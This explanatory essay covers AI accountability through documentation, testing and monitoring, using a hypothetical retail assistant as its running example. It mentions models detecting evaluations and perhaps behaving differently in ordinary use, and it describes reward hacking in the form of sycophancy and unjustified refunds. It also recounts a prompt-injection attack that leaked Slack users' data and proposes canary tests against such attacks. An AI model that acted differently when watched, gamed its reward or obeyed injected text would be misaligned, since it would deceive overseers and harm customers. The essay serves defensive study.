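# Documentation, testing and post-deployment monitoring in AI accountability

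## What documentation, testing and monitoring each contribute

Accountability for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means having to answer for the system, its behaviour and its effects to someone who can demand an explanation and a remedy, such as a customer, a regulator, a judge or the organisation's own board. An algorithm is neither a moral nor a legal agent, as Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) note in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a proposal for auditing AI systems from inside the companies that build them. The duty to answer therefore falls on the organisations that design and deploy the system.

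Documentation, testing and post-deployment monitoring give an organisation the evidence it needs to explain and correct failures. Documentation is a dated record of a system's purpose, data, origins, design choices, changes, known limits and the people responsible for it. Testing examines the system's behaviour under conditions the tester chooses, before the system is released or changed. Post-deployment monitoring measures the system and its effects in real use. Each should, in principle, catch some problems that the others miss.

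The evidence is often split between organisations. A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses it, sometimes in its own product and sometimes after further training. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a policy report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says that both should be accountable. Developers make the early decisions and know the most about them, while where and how deployers use the model shapes its effects on people.

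### What each layer can reveal

Documentation covers the causes of a system's behaviour, and a reader can study it before the system has produced any output. They can check whether the data suit the purpose or whether a design choice makes a particular failure more likely. Much of its value comes from recording provenance, meaning where data or a model came from and what was done to it along the way. An outsider who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot see this directly. Developers may publish part of the record as a system card, a report on a model or system that covers its uses, limits, tests and safeguards. The organisation's own staff work from the risk register, which lists each suspected failure with its cause, severity, owner, test and monitor.

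*Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, summarises research on a model used in US health care. The model scored patients so that hospitals could offer extra care to those most at risk, and its developers had used health-care spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same level of need, so the model gave them lower scores and identified too few of them for extra care, even though race was not an input. A reviewer who saw in a design record that spending stood in for need could have questioned that choice before the model scored anyone.

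However, a record contains only what its writers knew and chose to include. Raji and colleagues call the designer's picture of a system before release an idealisation, and cite research that found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and web journalism.

Testing replaces the designer's expectations with observed behaviour. The tester controls the conditions and can repeat them. Testers can also try dangerous or unusual inputs when no member of the public is on the other end, which makes testing the natural place to look for rare but severe failures. Its limits follow from the same control. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give several reasons why results from a controlled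 setting may not carry over:

- An AI system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.
- Real users interact with it in more ways than a tester can reproduce.
- Some models have detected that an evaluation was under way, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

A tester may also measure the wrong thing. Scoring the health-care model on how well it predicted spending, for example, would have checked it against the quantity that caused the harm. Raji and colleagues draw a comparison from environmental studies to a power plant that runs reliably while it pollutes.

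Monitoring covers what happens with real users over time. Rao and colleagues count any measurement, continuous or occasional, made once a system is in even partial operation. Of the three layers, only monitoring can expose drift as it happens, meaning a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or setting that makes earlier test results less valid. However, it detects a failure only after users have encountered it. What it reveals also depends on what the organisation decides to measure. Researchers exposed the bias in the health-care model by comparing the health of Black and White patients who had received the same score. Tracking the scores alone would not have revealed it. Monitoring may also detect a problem clearly without showing its cause, and Raji and colleagues warn that problems which emerge after deployment can become difficult or impossible to trace.

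| Layer | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Likely causes of failure, before the system runs | Facts nobody wrote down, behaviour nobody foresaw, changes since the last entry |
| Testing | Behaviour under chosen conditions, including rare and dangerous ones | Conditions nobody chose, and behaviour that differs between tests and real use |
| Monitoring | Behaviour and effects with real users over time, including drift | Harm before it reaches users, effects nobody measures and, often, the cause |

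Guidance on AI risk mentions testing more often than monitoring or documentation. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 recommended measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. It classed 127 of them as testing and auditing, 50 as post-deployment monitoring and 37 as system documentation. Saeri and colleagues caution that how often a measure is mentioned need not reflect its importance or adoption. They also found that many of the measures do not specify which risk they address. An organisation could therefore pick a documentation practice, a test and a monitor that each concern a different failure.

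### How the layers depend on one another

An example shows how documentation, testing and monitoring connect. Suppose a retailer puts an AI assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about deliveries, returns and refunds. The assistant runs on a supplier's language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and takes its facts from the retailer's help pages. According to the assistant's documentation, one department edits those pages, another runs the assistant, and neither has to tell the other about a change.

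That entry shows one way the assistant could fail, by answering from a returns policy that no longer applies. Staff can test for this by changing a page, asking about the new rule and counting the wrong answers. The error rate at release becomes the baseline against which the retailer compares later behaviour. After launch, staff sample real conversations and check whether the error rate has risen above the baseline. If a customer loses a refund because of a wrong answer, that is an incident, meaning an event in which a system's behaviour or use caused harm or came close to it. Investigators then look for the cause. If the record omitted the cause or described it wrongly, they correct the record and then change the test and the monitor to match.

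The literature supports each link in this sequence. In the five-stage audit that Raji and colleagues propose, auditors collect the documents to decide what to test. GAO asks organisations to define precise, consistent and reproducible performance metrics and to set how much drift they will accept, because a limit on drift is of little use without a measured starting point. Rao and colleagues say that findings from real use can improve design and testing before the next release. When the developer and the deployer are separate organisations, they have to share information. NTIA wants developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report refinements and actual impacts back.

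### The medical-device precedent

Medical-device makers came to a similar arrangement through product failures, decades before AI developers took an interest in it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued quality rules for devices in 1978 that covered manufacture, packing, storage and installation, but not design. *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) explains why the FDA later added design. When the agency examined recalls from October 1983 to September 1989, it attributed about 44 percent of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls to errors or deficiencies in design. The products ranged from patient chair lifts to pacemakers and ventilators. A study of recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1991 attributed over 90 percent of software-related device failures to design-related errors, generally a failure to validate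 the software before routine production.

A factory inspector who compares each unit with the drawings cannot catch a mistake in the drawings. Congress gave FDA authority over device design in 1990, and the resulting "design controls", documented checks on how a maker designs a device, took effect in June 1997. The recall figures are good evidence of where defects began but weaker evidence that design controls work, because FDA claimed only that adequate controls might have prevented those defects.

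The process starts from the device's intended use, which determines how much control the design needs. Raji and colleagues give the example of a tongue depressor, a simple piece of wood that differs from a Popsicle stick in its stated purpose of moving the tongue aside for an examination. It belongs in the lowest risk class, and a deep brain implant in the highest. The same reasoning applies to software, they add, since one algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different risks.

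The manufacturer works out detailed requirements from the intended use. FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) calls a solid foundation of requirements the "single most important design control activity". A marketing note that a product "must be portable" is not enough, because engineers need to know the limits on weight, shock, moisture and temperature. Verification then establishes that the design conforms to the requirements, and validation establishes that the finished device meets its users' needs and intended use. FDA compares this to car design, where engineers verify fuel efficiency by testing prototypes, and may validate it once a representative sample of drivers has used production cars and judged the efficiency adequate. A design can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements were wrong.

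The manufacturer keeps the evidence in a design history file, which records requirements, reviews, checks and changes. The file also includes a hazard analysis that the manufacturer must update as new risks appear. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer monitors it for safety problems (post-market surveillance). Every later change goes through design control again, including corrections based on the analysis of failed products. This process has all the main parts of the AI arrangement: a record that starts from purpose, checks against that record, monitoring in use and a way to use the findings to revise the design.

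FDA has since revised the rules. Under its *Quality Management System Regulation*, in force since 2 February 2026, manufacturers follow the international standard ISO 13485, whose requirements the agency considers substantially similar to the old ones. The FDA Group's *FDA Issues Technical Amendments to Align Device Regulations With the New QMSR*, a trade newsletter article, reports that references to the design history file now point to "design and development files".

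### The arrival of the model in AI

In 2020, Raji and colleagues applied the precedent to AI. They proposed an "algorithmic design history file" that would let a reader reconstruct the key decisions and events in a system's development. They acknowledged that the precedent fits AI poorly. AI developers tend to work in fast, repeated cycles and often leave requirements unwritten, so an auditor may be unable to trace a bad output to a requirement. Models also mix their data sources, which makes it hard to change one thing without changing others. And a technology with many possible uses has no single intended use to start from. They still suggested that explicit documentation of purpose, data and model could expose hazards earlier. They supported this by analogy with other industries and illustrated their method on two hypothetical projects, so the proposal is plausible engineering practice,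 but its effect has not been measured.

GAO's framework followed in June 2021. It contains 31 key practices under four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring) and gives auditors questions to ask and procedures to follow for each practice. Testing falls mainly under performance, while documentation recurs under all four principles. Organisations should record technical specifications, the origins of their data, their assessment methods and results, and the outcome of monitoring along with any corrective action. Under the monitoring principle, they should also identify the conditions under which they may expand a system beyond its current use.

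GAO drew on a two-day expert forum in September 2020, a literature review and interviews, and counted a practice as "key" if at least two independent sources described it as important. This is a reasonable way to establish what experts agree on, but it does not show how many failures the practices prevent, separately or together. Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers, found that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring were still at an early stage. NIST (2026) lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among its open questions.

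An omission in the documentation can pass through testing and monitoring as well. If nobody at the retailer writes down that the help pages can change without notice, nobody has a reason to test for outdated answers, and there is no baseline for them. Staff who sample conversations may then read a confident statement of last year's policy and mark it correct. But testing and monitoring may also catch the fault without help from the documentation. A curious tester may stumble on it, and a customer who has lost a refund may complain whether or not anyone predicted the problem.

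The value of testing and monitoring depends largely on how independent they are of the documentation. FDA gives the example of an x-ray machine whose designers had left exposure control to software. Late in development, a risk analysis found failures that could overexpose patients, and the manufacturer had to add an expensive back-up timer. FDA describes the timer as independent, and that independence made it valuable as a safeguard because it could detect an overlong exposure even when the software did not.

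## Writing documentation that points to likely risks

A documentation entry helps testers if it gives them a reason to suspect a particular failure. They can't tell much about what to test from "We trained the model on customer-service data." If the entry adds that the data cover three years of chats and that the returns policy changed during that time, they know to ask the system about returns.

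The retailer built its assistant by fine-tuning a supplier's language model on 200,000 past chats between customers and staff. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The retailer then used customers' ratings as a reward, so that training made highly rated kinds of answer more common. The assistant can look up orders and issue refunds, and it handles 50,000 conversations a day.

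### What to record

The record starts with what the system is for, who will use it and which uses the organisation has ruled out. Readers should suspect that people will try the excluded uses anyway. Suppose the retailer rules out advice on whether a food product is safe for someone with an allergy. Customers already asking the assistant about an order will ask it about allergies too, so testers should check that it passes those questions to staff. Raji and colleagues also expect designers to anticipate reasonable and foreseeable misuse.

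The entries on data cover where the data came from, what they contain and everything the organisation did to them before training. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) warn that a model is unlikely to perform well if its deployment setting differs from its training or evaluation data, or if the data reflect unwanted social biases. A reader should therefore look for differences between the data and the intended use. The retailer's chats leave out customers who phoned or gave up, so the assistant may handle their problems badly. Processing can also cause failures. If staff deleted the chats that ended in an argument, the assistant will have been trained on few examples of an employee politely refusing a request. If staff left in names and addresses, the assistant may repeat them to a stranger.

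One reason to record which earlier models contributed to a new one is that some training data pass on traits that nobody could spot by reading the data. The entry should give the exact version of the base model and name any other model that wrote or rewrote training data, since the new model may have inherited faults from any of them. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025), a study of a tool that drafts risk reports, gives the example of BERT, a widely used language model, and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from it. The published documentation for both notes similar gender and racial biases. If the retailer had used a second model to make its chats more polite, testers would want to know whether that model tended to give in to complaints.

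A reward signal is the score that training pushes a model to raise. The reader should ask how the model could earn a high score without doing its job. Customers may rate the assistant highly for agreeing with them when they are wrong about the returns policy, or for giving them a refund they were not due. Customer satisfaction is a proxy for a correct answer in this case, much as spending was a proxy for need in the health-care model.

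For each tool, the record should state what the system can read, what it can change and how much it can do without a person's approval. These permissions largely determine how much harm a mistake can do. An assistant that can only write text might mislead a customer about a refund. If it can also issue refunds, it can lose the retailer's money, and if it can read orders, it could show one customer another's address. It helps to read this entry alongside the one on rewards, because the ratings encourage the assistant to please customers, and the refund tool lets it do so at the retailer's expense.

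The record also needs a dated list of changes. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) reports that many respondents to its inquiry wanted developers to record test results and recalibrations for each version of a system. One respondent wanted deployers to record what they deployed, what had changed since development and what problems they met. Any change after the last test is a reason to suspect that the test's result no longer holds. For the retailer, such changes include a new version of the supplier's model and an edit to the help pages.

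The last entry records who approved what. Music-industry groups proposed to NTIA that records name those responsible for gathering the training material, for the base model, for fine-tuning and for deployment. A tester then knows whom to ask and can also spot gaps between decisions. Raji and colleagues cite a finding from safety engineering that decisions can each be correct in their own context and still cause trouble when they interact. If the retailer's training team approved the use of ratings and its payments team approved the refund tool, but nobody approved the combination, the reader should suspect that nobody has considered how the two interact.

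Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in design checklists, since people can tick the boxes without thinking, and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. A checklist could ask "How could the assistant get a high rating for a wrong answer?" instead of "Has the team reviewed the reward?", so that someone has to think of a failure to answer it.

There is less agreement on how much to keep. The company Audit AI told NTIA that organisations should keep at least what someone would need to retrain the model, including the dataset, the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). An investigator could use these to rebuild the retailer's assistant, but would also need a record of why anyone thought ratings were a good reward. NTIA agrees that organisations should keep the documentation throughout development and deployment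 and for some years afterwards. Respondents suggested periods from three years to at least seven.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers have several standard forms for this information. One is the datasheet, which describes a dataset. Gebru and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In their version, the dataset's creators explain why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what it is suitable for, and how they will distribute and maintain it.

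A model card describes how developers built a trained model, what they assumed, what they intend it for and how well it performs for different groups of people. A system card covers the whole product, which usually combines a model with instructions, tools, filters and other safeguards, and can behave differently from the model alone.

Raji and colleagues use an invented case to show why one kind of document cannot replace another. A company wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet for CelebA, the collection of photographs used to build the smile detector, shows that about 78 percent of the people in it are 45 or younger, so a reader might suspect that the detector works less well on older faces. The model card points to a different risk, that someone might treat a smile as evidence of happiness.

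Neither form covers the booth itself. A customer who does not smile for photographs, perhaps because they are autistic or come from a culture with other customs, may be unable to get a picture. Raji and colleagues suggest remedies such as asking permission on the screen and leaving the smile trigger off by default. These are features of the product, so they would belong in a system card.

| Form | Subject | Failures it can point to | What it tends to leave out |
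|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Missing groups, biased labels, private information | How a model behaves after training on the data |
| Model card | A trained model | Poor performance for some groups, unsuitable uses | The tools and safeguards of a particular product |
| System card | A model with its tools and safeguards | Dangerous behaviour that gets past the safeguards | What deployers later change, and often the details of the training data |

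The gap on training data has a commercial cause. Raji and colleagues note that companies often protect their data as trade secrets, so outside auditors cannot see them, and a published card is unlikely to reveal them either. A system card for a general-purpose model also describes the system that the developer tested. The supplier could use its card to warn the retailer that the base model sometimes invents facts, but could not mention the 200,000 chats, the ratings or the refund tool, because the retailer added them. The retailer therefore has to write its own system card, at least for internal use.

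Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues make a similar distinction between risks from a model, such as a bias in its training data, and risks from a use, such as the effect of that bias on people in a meeting the model transcribes. They found that model cards rarely help with either. In July 2024, only about 14 percent of the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had a section on risks.

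### Why testing comes fourth

Raji and colleagues divide an internal audit into five stages:

1. In scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could affect. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and they hardly touch the system.
2. In mapping, they find out who built which part, interview those people, review the history of the design and start a list of possible failures in order of priority.
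3. In artifact collection, they use a checklist to gather the documents that the developers should have produced, including datasheets and model cards.
4. In testing, they try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, and estimate how likely each failure is.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the expectations they set during scoping, agree on remedies with the engineers and write the final report.

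Testing comes fourth because a system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, and the first three stages help auditors choose which to test and establish which errors matter. The paper's other invented case is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A wrong flag may lead the authorities to separate a family that could have recovered, and if the tool misses a case, a child may be injured or die. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between these errors, and Raji and colleagues regard the balance between them as a question of values that an organisation has to answer openly. The smile detector can make the same two types of error, but at worst they annoy or exclude a customer.

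Auditors who write down what they expect before they see any results also cannot quietly lower their standard to match what the system does.

In practice, documents are often missing or scattered across teams. Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write them retrospectively or to make the developers do so. The auditor should date any such document and mark it as a reconstruction, since people who know how a project turned out may remember their reasons differently.

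There are good objections to a fixed order. Auditors who spend weeks reading the developers' documents may come to share the developers' assumptions. Internal auditors also share an employer with the developers, a limitation Raji and colleagues acknowledge. It would be sensible to have someone who has not read the documents try the system too. The order applies only to the audit, and engineers should still test throughout development. Raji and colleagues also want auditors to revise the list of failures as results come in.

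### Building the risk register

The list that auditors start during mapping comes from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in safety engineering. A team lists the ways a design could fail, works out the causes and effects of each, and decides which to deal with first. Engineers in aerospace and medical devices use FMEA widely. In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied it to ethical risks in a large deployed AI system.

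The team first collects known problems from research on similar systems, the documentation and interviews with the people who built the system. Published lists of risks can fill some gaps. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes one from IBM that groups risks by where they arise, such as in a model's inputs or outputs. An organisation can go through the list, plan for the risks that apply to its use and record the ones that do not, because a later change can make them relevant. For example, before the assistant could issue refunds, the retailer would have been right to reject unjustified refunds as a risk.

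Raji and colleagues rate each risk as high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity. A common form of FMEA uses three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection difficulty is how hard it would be to notice in time. The team multiplies them:

priority = severity × occurrence × detection difficulty

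The retailer's team reads its documentation and enters three failures:

| Failure | Cause, according to the documentation | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with customers' false claims | Customer ratings as the reward | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| Issuing unjustified refunds | The same reward, plus the refund tool | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 |
| Leaking another customer's data | Names left in the training chats, plus access to orders | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |

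The scores are judgements, so the register should include the reasons for them. A customer might insist that they have 60 days to return an item when they have 30. If the assistant agrees, the customer may wait too long and lose their money, so the team gives this failure a 7 for severity. It is also hard to detect, because a customer who got the answer they wanted is unlikely to complain and may even leave a good rating. Refunds are slightly easier to check, since each one leaves a payment record. The team expects leaks to be rare, and someone who receives a stranger's address may report it.

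The training team could be responsible for the false claims and the payments team for the refunds. The leak has two possible causes in different parts of the system, so whoever is responsible for it needs authority over both parts.

### Why the product misleads

A leak of personal data is the most serious of the three failures, but it ranks last. Even if the team rescored it, its product could not exceed 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 while its occurrence score stayed at 2, and unjustified refunds score 210. By this method, a fatal failure that left no trace would also rank below unjustified refunds if the team expected it to be as rare as the leak.

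The difficulty comes from multiplying scores that only show order. Multiplication treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4, but the scale only establishes that it is worse. The products also look more precise than they are. If the team raised each of its three scores for refunds by one point, the product would be 7 × 6 × 8 = 336, the same as for false claims. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by one point on each scale, and here that would be enough to close a gap of 126 points.

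Leaving out detection difficulty does not solve the problem. Severity times occurrence gives 42 for false claims, 30 for refunds and 18 for leaks, so the order stays the same.

The retailer could correct the order by putting any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 at the top of the register, whatever its product, and using the product only to rank the rest. The leak would then come first, followed by false claims and refunds. The retailer should also require a test for every failure at the top before release, and give the failure's owner the power to stop the release. These safeguards make particular sense for harm that nobody can undo, such as revealing someone's address to a stranger. The retailer can still correct a wrong answer or write off a refund.

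Rare failures also matter because the assistant handles so many conversations. At 50,000 conversations a day, one data leak per 100,000 conversations would mean a leak about every two days, or roughly 180 a year.

The rule has two weaknesses. A manager who wants to release on time has a reason to score a failure 8 instead of 9, and if the team gives out too many 9s, the rule no longer helps it choose. The retailer can reduce both problems by writing a description of each severity level in advance and having two people score severity before anyone discusses how likely the failure is.

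A scoring rule can only rank failures that someone has listed. FMEA also considers failures one at a time, while the retailer's can combine. For example, the assistant might agree with a customer's claim that a parcel never arrived, then pay the customer. Raji and colleagues cite criticism that governance based only on risk failed to anticipate the largest effects of new technology, such as the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest also asking open "what if" questions about the wider setting. This seems a reasonable addition, although they do not test whether it finds more problems.

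### Evidence that documentation helps people notice risks

All of this assumes that documentation helps readers notice risks they would otherwise miss. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested that assumption in a small randomised experiment. She gave 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning a set of photographs and a brief from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces, then to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd had chosen the 171 photographs so that about 71 percent appeared to show men and 89 percent white people. Eleven participants also received a datasheet. Everyone had about 25 minutes to plan an approach while thinking aloud, and Boyd did not mention ethics until the end of the interview that followed.

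Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging, but the groups are too small to establish that the datasheet made a difference. If it had made none, random assignment would still have put at least seven of the 11 people who raised a problem in the datasheet group about 15 percent of the time. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first problem, while the others were looking at the photographs or the brief.

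It is also unclear which part of the datasheet helped. It included a warning that the data were mostly male and white, so some participants may have repeated that warning instead of working out a risk from the facts. However, Boyd found that about half of the observations the datasheet prompted came while people were reading technical passages, such as those on how the images were selected. This is some evidence that a plain account of where data came from can make a reader suspicious.

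All 12 participants without a datasheet had named at least one of the problems by the end of the interview, five of them only after Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. An organisation could therefore get part of the benefit by asking its engineers the same question, which takes much less work than writing a datasheet. The datasheet may have worked partly by showing participants that these issues were relevant to their job.

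Ten of the 11 people who received the datasheet opened it, although nobody told them to. Three remarked on its length and went elsewhere, then came back when they had questions about the data. This suggests that a long document can still be useful if readers can find what they need in it.

Participants who noticed a problem favored different remedies. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted the photographs to match the criminal population. Two considered darkening the skin in existing photographs, and one of them then decided against it. So an entry in the retailer's register needs an owner who can decide what to do about it.

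There are several other reasons for caution. Participants came from a meetup group, online forums and personal referrals, and averaged three and a half years of experience. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests after the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on people's minds. Boyd coded the recordings herself and found it hard to say exactly when someone had recognised a problem. She therefore did not report how quickly participants recognised problems, although she states in her abstract that engineers with datasheets noticed them earlier.

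The *RiskRAG* studies had more participants and instead tested whether RiskRAG's risk reports would improve on existing ones. RiskRAG retrieves model cards of similar models and records of real incidents, and a language model turns them into a list of risks, each with example uses and suggested remedies. In the first study, 50 developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a model for a chatbot that would help screen job applicants. Each developer saw a RiskRAG report for one model and the risk sections of an ordinary model card for another.

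Seventy-four percent of participants chose RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, participants rated it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the model card, and 4.08 for offering clear remedies, compared with 3.08. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues found no significant difference in whether the risks were easy to understand or relevant to the task. The lack of a difference in relevance is disappointing for a tool that aims to connect risks to particular uses.

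In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. They explained their choice, read a risk report and a short account of a past incident, and then chose again. Everyone did this once with RiskRAG and once with a model card. Three of the researchers scored the explanations by counting the risks and remedies mentioned and judging how well participants weighed the benefits against the risks. With RiskRAG, the scores rose for all three groups, but the difference was statistically significant only for developers and designers.

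Part of that gain may reflect the longer list of risks in the RiskRAG report, since a participant who copied two extra risks from it would have scored higher. The researchers also deliberately picked models of similar quality, so there was no right answer, and the study could not show whether anyone made a better choice.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues conclude that the tool encouraged more careful decisions, but their measurements support this only weakly. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence for extra caution comes mainly from participants' comments. The researchers also acknowledge that both studies were one-off exercises in controlled settings, so it is unclear whether people would keep reading such reports carefully in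 their everyday work.

A tool like this could give the retailer a first draft of its register, if someone checks it. In one case, RiskRAG listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that could only read images. It also prioritizes risks that affect many uses or have already caused a recorded incident, so a rare and serious failure with no known precedent could end up near the bottom of its list, as the data leak did when the retailer multiplied its scores. The retailer would therefore need to apply its severity rule to the draft.

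## Turning the documentation into tests

The retailer's risk register lists three failures, with data leaks at the top, but each is still a suspicion. Before anyone tests for one, the team should decide and write down which behaviour counts as the failure, under what conditions to look for it, how much of it to accept and what to do if the assistant fails.

"The assistant should handle refunds properly" does not work as a test, because two people could read the same conversation and disagree about the result. "The assistant must not pay a refund on an order that does not qualify under the current returns policy" is better, because a tester can check each payment against the policy. The register also helps testers choose the test conditions. It lists customer ratings as a cause of unjustified refunds, so the test should include customers who would be satisfied only by a refund, such as people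 who threaten a bad review or claim that an employee promised them the money. Testers who did not know the cause might send only polite requests.

Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether the assistant passed, which is called an oracle in software testing. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, argues that the evidence should come from what the system did, not what it displayed. If a customer opts out of having their chats used for training, the tester should check whether later chats still enter a training dataset, because an on-screen confirmation proves little. For refunds, the oracle is the payment record, because the assistant could tell a customer that they do not qualify and pay them anyway.

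The pass mark should depend on how much harm the retailer is willing to accept. Suppose the average unjustified refund costs $30. If the assistant paid an unjustified refund in 1 percent of its 50,000 daily conversations, the retailer would lose about $5.5 million a year. At 0.1 percent it would lose about $550,000, which the retailer decides is the most it can accept.

| Failure | Behaviour to measure | Conditions | Pass mark | If the assistant fails |
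|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking another customer's data | Any detail of an invented customer in an answer, link or tool call | Direct requests, impersonation, instructions hidden in order notes | No leaks | The owner stops the release |
| Agreeing with false claims | Confirming a returns rule that differs from the current policy | Customers who misstate the rule and insist | At most 10 failures in 1,000 conversations | The team changes the reward and tests again |
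| Issuing unjustified refunds | A payment on an order that does not qualify | 3,000 conversations based on past chats, plus a separate set of customers who plead, threaten or lie | No unjustified refunds in either set | The assistant launches without the refund tool |

A failed test does not have to delay the whole release. The retailer can remove the refund tool and have staff approve refunds. The assistant's habit of agreeing with customers is harder to remove because it comes from training. Agreeing before a test on how to respond to a failure makes it harder for a manager who has already announced a launch date to explain away a bad result.

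### Deciding what matters in a particular setting

The register covers ways the assistant might fail, but it may omit what customers and staff want from it or how they will change their habits in response to it. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a process to find this out before anyone picks a metric. This process, called context specification, turns the concerns of people in a workplace into "constructs", which are explicit definitions of the properties, behaviour or outcomes that an evaluation should capture.

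The evaluators first interview the people who will decide on the system, use it, answer for it or be affected by it. They also read the organisation's policies, logs and descriptions of how work gets done. Interviews matter because time pressure and informal workarounds rarely appear in documents. The evaluators then group the concerns they find into constructs and describe how the system's behaviour could plausibly lead to each outcome, which Holmes and colleagues call a linking mechanism. They put the results in a Context Brief, which connects each concern to a construct and to observable signs. The brief also separates questions that a computer test can answer from those that require watching people use the system.

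In one invented example, a publicly owned rail company wants an AI tool to rank applicants for jobs controlling trains. Recruiters can also ask a chatbot about each candidate. One concern is that employees may rely on the tool too much, because recruiters with many applications and little time may trust the top of the list. The evaluators would therefore want to know how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself. They could not learn this by testing the ranking model alone.

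Holmes and colleagues expect evaluations without context specification to run into three problems. One is that evaluators attribute an effect to the model when something else caused it. If the retailer launched its assistant and extended its returns period in the same month, it might credit the assistant for a fall in complaints that the longer returns period caused.

A test can also rely on a brittle proxy, a measure that looks rigorous but stops tracking what it is meant to measure. The retailer might count conversations that end without a transfer to staff as successes, but that number would also rise if more customers gave up. The number of customers who contact the retailer again about the same order within a week would be harder to misread.

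The remaining problem is that organisations base decisions on metrics with no stable relationship to the effects on people. A supplier might advertise its model's score on school examination questions. Even if the score were accurate, the retailer could not use it to estimate how many customers would lose money through a wrong answer about returns.

These are sensible warnings, but Holmes and colleagues have yet to show that their process prevents the problems. They leave trials in real deployments to future work. They also acknowledge that the process needs adequate internal documents, which are often incomplete or out of date, and skilled people to run it, whom many organisations lack. The retailer could start with a simpler version by asking a few returns staff what they expect to go wrong. If they say that customers often misread the assistant's answers and then phone to complain, the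 team can add that problem to its register.

### Choosing the kind of test

Controlled tests are easier to repeat, while tests in realistic settings capture more of what people do. Holmes and colleagues treat this as a trade-off and choose between them based on the construct being measured. A computer test may be enough for behaviour that does not depend on people, such as whether the assistant quotes the right returns period, but it cannot show whether busy employees will stop checking the assistant's work.

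A benchmark, one of the more controlled kinds of test, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so it is easy to rerun and allows a fair comparison between models. The retailer could use one to choose between two suppliers, but no general benchmark covers its refund tool. Most benchmarks test a model alone, and Rao and colleagues note that models are often part of larger systems that benchmarks do not currently measure.

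The team needs scenario tests, which put the whole product in a situation that could arise in use. For example, a tester might create an order that arrived 45 days ago, set the returns period to 30 days and have a customer demand a refund. Each scenario can correspond to a line in the register, and the team can rerun it after every change. The weakness of these tests is that they cover only situations someone has thought of.

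In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, skilled people try to make the system fail. This suits severe failures such as data leaks, because testers do not have to wait for a rare failure to occur by chance. Kota describes how researchers at PromptArmor, a security company, tested the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service. They showed that text in a public channel could make the assistant put a user's private information in a link. Slack fixed the problem and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

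Kota recommends testing for this with a canary, a harmless invented detail that should never appear outside a particular place. The retailer could give an invented customer a distinctive address and hide an instruction in another customer's order note. If the address appears in any answer, link or tool call made for someone else, the assistant has leaked it. The tester does not have to judge whether an answer is suspicious, and the test puts no real customer at risk.

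But adversarial testing does not produce a failure rate. If the testers cause a leak, they have shown that one is possible, but if they fail, they have shown only that they did not find one in the time they had, and they may have looked in the wrong places. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The register gives adversarial testers somewhere to start, but they should have time to go beyond it.

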